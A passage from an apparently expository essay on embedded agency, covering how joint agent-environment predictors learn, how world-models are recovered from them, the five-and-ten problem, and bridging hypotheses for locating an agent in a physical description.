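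However, Wyeth and Hutter proved that some action sequences prevent a mixture of joint distributions from learning even the environment that returns each action as the reward. AIXI's usual mixture always learns this environment. They also proved that rescaling the joint mixture's predictions at every step so that they sum to 1 restores learning in every deterministic environment. They doubted that this would extend to random environments but did not settle the question.

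Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a joint predictor with a reflective oracle avoids the failure. The proof builds a hybrid hypothesis. For percepts, it follows the rule "the reward equals the action". For actions, about which the rule is silent, it copies the predictor's own probabilities. Thanks to the oracle, this hybrid is in the predictor's class, so the predictor can do only a limited amount worse than the hybrid. On the actions the two are equal, so the whole difference comes from the percepts:

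Σ ln(1/ξ(eₜ | hₜ₋₁aₜ)) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2

Here K is the length in bits of a program for the hybrid, and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, then for any sequence of actions, the predictor gives the true percept a probability of 1/2 or less no more than 100 times. Kusum extends the result to rules that give probabilities, or only upper and lower bounds on them. An agent can therefore learn how its environment responds even if it has no good hypothesis about its own behaviour.

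### Recovering a world-model from a joint model

To plan with a joint model, an agent has to turn it back into a function of its actions. It can do so by division:

P(e | h, a) = P(a, e | h) / Σ P(a, e′ | h), where the sum runs over all percepts e′

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, study the function this recovers. If the agent never takes the action a after the history h, the sum is 0 and the fraction is undefined, so they let the function return a special failure symbol at that step and every later one. They prove that the joint model's predictive states determine everything else about the function, which needs at most one more state than the joint model has.

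An agent that alternates between WAIT and PRESS has a joint model with two predictive states, "about to WAIT" and "about to PRESS". The recovered function has these two states and a failure state. The full world-model of the charging machine needs infinitely many states, but the recovered function makes no prediction for a second WAIT in a row. The machine that jams after ten WAITs gives the same recovered function.

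In Baltieri and colleagues' example, an agent can either hold a hidden bit fixed or replace it with a fresh coin toss, while a noisy sensor reports the bit's value. Each hold gives the agent more evidence about the bit, so the full model needs infinitely many states. Their controller never holds more than twice in a row. Its joint model has five states, and the recovered function has six. A network trained on such an agent's records could therefore predict them perfectly with a compact model that doesn't cover other behaviour.

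These gaps disappear if every action has a positive probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore requires its mixtures to give every history a probability above 0, and notes that including one uniformly random universe in the class is enough. This makes the division possible, but the resulting predictions can be bad. Suppose an agent's class contains only two universes. One, with weight 0.999, is the charging machine with an agent that alternates between WAIT and PRESS, starting with WAIT. In the other, all actions and percepts are random. If the agent considers PRESS at the first step, the first universe is ruled out, because it gave that action probability 0. The agent then predicts a reward with probability 1/2 from the random universe, although pressing with an empty cell never produces a reward. It also predicts 1/2 at every later step, twice what alternating earns.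 The agent presses, and no evidence can correct it, since only one universe is left. The convergence theorem does not apply, because neither universe contains an agent that acts this way.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a less artificial version. An agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore associates turning right with being damaged, and keeps turning left for that reason alone.

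Agents that reason by logical proof can go wrong in a similar way. In the "five-and-ten problem", an agent can take $5 or $10. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it earns 5, and if it takes $10, it earns 0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

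A world-model avoids both errors because its prediction for each action does not depend on how likely the agent is to take it. The predictions can still be wrong about untried actions, but the agent's knowledge of itself does not distort them.

Occasionally forcing the agent to act at random would give it evidence about the other actions, but that evidence can be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. The applicant might get away with a single random theft, but the interviewer would reject an applicant whose policy was to steal.

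The joint approach is also close to the standard form, because the environment model that an agent extracts from its mixture is a single function of histories and actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a conventional agent with this function as its only hypothesis would behave in the same way. However, the conventional agent would have no uncertainty about which universe it is in, which matters for methods such as Thompson sampling that explore by drawing a hypothesis at random. Splitting every universe into a policy and an environment and then mixing the environments generally gives a different function.

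### Finding the agent in a physical description

Joint models still assume a record already divided into actions and percepts. Given such a record, a boundary between agent and environment can always be drawn. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove that two transducers, each reading the other's outputs, can produce any joint process of two streams. Their experiments also started from a division that the researchers had chosen. They trained transformers to predict the combined output of two such transducers, and the networks kept a separate belief state for each transducer. Replacing one of these belief states changed the predictions almost exactly as Bayes' rule would.

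A physical description of the charging machine and its robot might list the voltage on every wire and how the voltages change. It would have the form S ⇝ S, with nothing labeled as an action or observation. To compare it with a history, the agent needs a second rule, for instance that a current in one wire is a PRESS and a high voltage in another is a lit lamp. Demski and Garrabrant call this rule a bridging hypothesis. Together, the physical description and the bridging hypothesis give a joint distribution over actions and percepts, from which the agent still has to recover a function of its actions.

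The agent has to score the bridge too, because a sufficiently complicated bridge can fit any history. It could contain the whole history as a list and use the physical world only as a clock to look up the next entry. For the charging machine, such a list grows by three bits per step, so a simplicity prior soon favours a short bridge to the right physics.

Simplicity is less helpful if the world contains copies of the agent. Suppose two identical robots have had the same history, one at an ordinary charging machine and the other at a machine that jams after ten WAITs. Two bridges with the same physics fit that history equally well but predict different results from ten WAITs. If one bridge is one bit longer, the prior gives it half the weight of the other, but it is far from clear that description length should determine which robot the agent expects to be. Demski and Garrabrant list reasoning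 about one's own copies as an open problem.

Soares asks what it means for a world to contain a given program, a question that comes before any scoring. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed an extreme answer in 2012, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's own tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence. Soares objects that the proposal requires someone to supply a distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the world, which is what a theory of learning should provide.

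Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) is an attempt to answer the question without a hand-written bridge. Its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the results of computations, including those of the agent's own program. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different result from the program would have meant a different physical state. The robot runs its control program in this sense, since a different result would have sent a different current to its motor. Wyeth and Hutter class the theory among the more extreme departures from AIXI. It drops the signature altogether, because the signature can't express the question of where the agent is. Every history in H* already lists the agent's actions and percepts, so someone must locate the agent before writing down any hypothesis.
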